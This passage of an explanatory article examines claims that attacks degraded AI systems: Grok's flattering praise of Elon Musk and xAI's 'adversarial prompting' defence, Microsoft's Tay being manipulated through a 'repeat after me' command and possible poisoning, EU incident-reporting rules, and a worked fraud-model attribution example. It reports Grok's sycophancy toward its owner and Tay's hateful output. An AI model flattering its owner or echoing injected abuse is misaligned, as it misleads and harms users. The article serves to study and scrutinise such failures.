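In November, Grok described Musk as fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, which means writing questions designed to make a chatbot misbehave. If that was the whole explanation, Grok should have answered ordinary questions normally.

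Users often didn't need an attack to make Grok favour Elon Musk. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* quotes a plain question about whether LeBron James or Musk was fitter. Moore, writing for the British broadcaster LBC, reports that Grok always favoured Musk when users asked it to compare him with people like James, Einstein or Mike Tyson. The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (2025) describes the same preference in every category over the previous week, and The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found it on almost any subject.

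Musk's explanation has some support. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) cites a Rolling Stone report that users were baiting Grok with increasingly absurd prompts. That could explain the most extreme answers, such as the claim that Musk would be better at resurrection than Jesus. But the flattery may have led to the baiting, since people who saw the first answers had an obvious reason to try for worse ones.

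These reports give examples, not rates, so they can't show how much the baiting added. An outsider could have measured this by asking Grok 100 neutral comparison questions and 100 leading ones about Musk, then repeating them with another famous businessman in his place. If Grok picked Musk in 90 of the neutral comparisons and 98 of the leading ones, and the other man in 20 and 60, it would favour Musk heavily even without baiting, which would add only 8 points. If Grok picked Musk in 20 of the neutral comparisons and 98 of the leading ones, Musk's explanation would be right.

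The experiment had to be done quickly. Moore reports that on the Friday of that week, Grok stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people. Someone who began testing the next day would have had to rely on answers that other users had saved.

xAI also changed Grok's instructions. According to Particle's *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*, an automated news summary, the company limited Grok's use of older posts by Musk and xAI as sources. If the summary is accurate, Grok had probably been drawing its opinion of Musk partly from such posts, and a plain question could set that off as easily as a hostile one. The repair is only weak evidence against Musk's explanation, though, because a company would also want to close a gap that attackers had exploited. The plain questions are stronger evidence, and they make adversarial prompting at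 most part of the cause.

### Tay and the coordinated attack

Microsoft had a better case when it blamed users in March 2016, because some of them were clearly trying to make its chatbot Tay misbehave. Tay talked to people on Twitter and other services and learned new language from them. In less than a day it was posting praise of Hitler. CNN (2016) reports that Tay would repeat whatever users wrote after the words "repeat after me", and that other users tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks.

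In its apology, preserved in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of people who had exploited a vulnerability. The Next Web (2016) noted that Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was. The claim that the attack was coordinated needs separate evidence, such as messages planning it or groups of accounts acting together, because many people sending the same command might only have copied one another.

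It also matters how much of the abuse Tay repeated and how much it had learned. If Tay was only repeating text, blocking the repeat command would have stopped the abuse. If it had learned from hostile conversations, the attack was poisoning, and Tay could have abused people who had never provoked it. Microsoft could have told the two apart by having new users talk to a saved copy of Tay without using the command.

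The attack on Tay also depended on a flaw in Tay's design. Microsoft says it had stress-tested Tay and studied how diverse groups of users behaved with it, but those tests evidently missed the flaw. The attack and the flaw were both necessary causes, so the explanation "it was an attack" was true but incomplete.

### Rules that require an early answer

European law can require an operator to report an incident long before it has finished investigating. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, covers security incidents at medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, and at some smaller ones. Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The deadlines below are outer limits, because both laws call for reports without delay.

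| Law | Latest deadline | What the operator must report |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | An early warning, including whether the operator suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
| NIS2, Article 23 | 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact, with any available technical signs of a compromise |
| NIS2, Article 23 | One month after the 72-hour notification | A detailed description, including the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident |
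| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after becoming aware | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link to the AI system |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 10 days after becoming aware | A death that the AI system caused or may have caused |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days after becoming aware | A widespread infringement of EU law, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

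A "yes" in the 24-hour warning means the operator suspects an attack, so journalists shouldn't report it as a finding. The fraud firm's estimated probability of an attack fell from 60% to 23% on the first day, so the firm could honestly have given opposite answers a few hours apart. Operators can correct the warning in the 72-hour notification.

The law is also meant to make early reporting less burdensome. Under Article 23, notifying the authorities does not by itself increase an operator's liability. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* limits the early warning to necessary information, so that reporting doesn't take staff away from handling the incident. An operator may still fear bad publicity or lawsuits.

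NIS2 is a poor fit for some attacks on AI. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The failed feed clearly meets this definition, but the disguised payments may not, because the criminals used the checkout as any customer would and the model worked as built. If the fraud firm is covered at all, it might have to report the outage but not the attack. The final report also refers to a single threat or root cause, although an operator can list several.

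Member states had until October 17, 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, according to IR-OS's *NIS2 Directive*. An operator therefore has to check its own country's version, which may be stricter. Equivalent sector-specific EU rules take precedence over NIS2.

A report under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act is not evidence that an attack made an AI system fail. Article 73 requires a report when a system has caused a serious incident or there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. Whether an attack caused the system to fail is a separate question. The link between the system and the incident can be indirect, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's summary of the European Commission's draft guidance. One example is a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after a clinician acts on it.

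A provider may file an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before telling the authorities. This legal requirement helps preserve evidence, as does copying the logs and the model before repairing anything.

Sources disagree about when the reporting duty in Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act begins to apply. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It kept the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026 and did not list Article 73 among the postponed parts. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) therefore treats the duty as in force since that date. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central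 bank, says the 2027 and 2028 dates also apply to reporting.

The text of the law supports the earlier date, but the difference may be small in practice because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed. The fraud firm's model is probably outside Article 73 in any case, because the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

### A model finding

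Suppose the fraud firm has finished its investigation and has to explain the result to its board, insurer and feed supplier. A useful finding might read as follows.

> The model's catch rate on web frauds fell from 90% to 78%, measured each time on 1,000 frauds with the same definition of fraud and the same time for labels to arrive. The probability that an attack contributed to the fall is over 99% with a prior of 5%, and about 94% with a prior of 0.6%, the lowest that the firm's records support. The strongest evidence is that shared accounts and devices link 100 of the latest week's frauds, and the calculation assumes that such a link appears in only one in 1,000 falls without an attack. The attack lowered the catch rate by about 6 points, half of the fall, based on a comparison with the app (95% interval 1.7 to 10.3 points) and a replay of the same week without the criminals' disguise.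 Stopping the attack alone would have prevented that loss, but 4 of the 6 points were lost only because the attack coincided with the feed outage. With the feed working, the attack would have lowered the rate by 2 points, and splitting the shared loss equally attributes 4 points to it. The new market lowered the rate by 3 points, and the outage would have lowered it by 3 without the attack. The firm excluded a bad release and poisoning during the past month, because last month's model does equally badly on the latest frauds, and it excluded faulty servers, because identical test payments got the same results on every machine. It has not excluded an unknown fault that affected only the website. A 3-point loss from such a fault would halve the estimate from the app, and a 6-point loss would reduce it to zero. The attack's effect would be 3.6 points if the model would have missed 40% of the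 criminals' frauds even without the disguise, and 9 points if logs show that the criminals stopped the feed.

Given these facts, it would be wrong to write in a press release that "criminals caused our fraud detection to fall by 12 points". Writing only that "a data outage affected our fraud detection" would be true but would hide the attack.

The interval doesn't account for an unknown fault on the website, so a reader who works for the insurer should ask for the website's release log before disputing the exact figures.

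### Questions to ask

These questions apply to any claim that an attack made an AI system worse.

- **What got worse, and compared with what?** A collection of shocking answers doesn't show a decline unless someone knows how often the system gave such answers before.
- **What did the attacker do?** "Malicious activity" is too vague to test. A named method, such as disguised payments or altered instructions, predicts particular traces and a particular delay.
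- **Why does the operator think it was deliberate?** Unauthorised access and unusual traffic can both have innocent explanations.
- **Did the system also fail where the attacker had no influence?** Plain questions to Grok were a good test of this, and so is the fraud firm's app.
- **What else changed at about the same time?** The operator should list its own releases, outages and surges in demand, and explain how it measured or excluded each one.
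- **How much of the fall did the attack cause?** The answer should come with a baseline, an interval and an explanation of how the operator counted losses that needed two causes.
- **Who reached the conclusion, and what would another answer have cost them?** An outside investigator helps only if the operator gave them the original records.
- **What can outsiders check, and is it still there?** Deleted posts, expired logs and an undocumented repair can make a true claim impossible to confirm.
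- **What evidence would change the operator's mind?** If nothing would, the claim rests on the operator's word.
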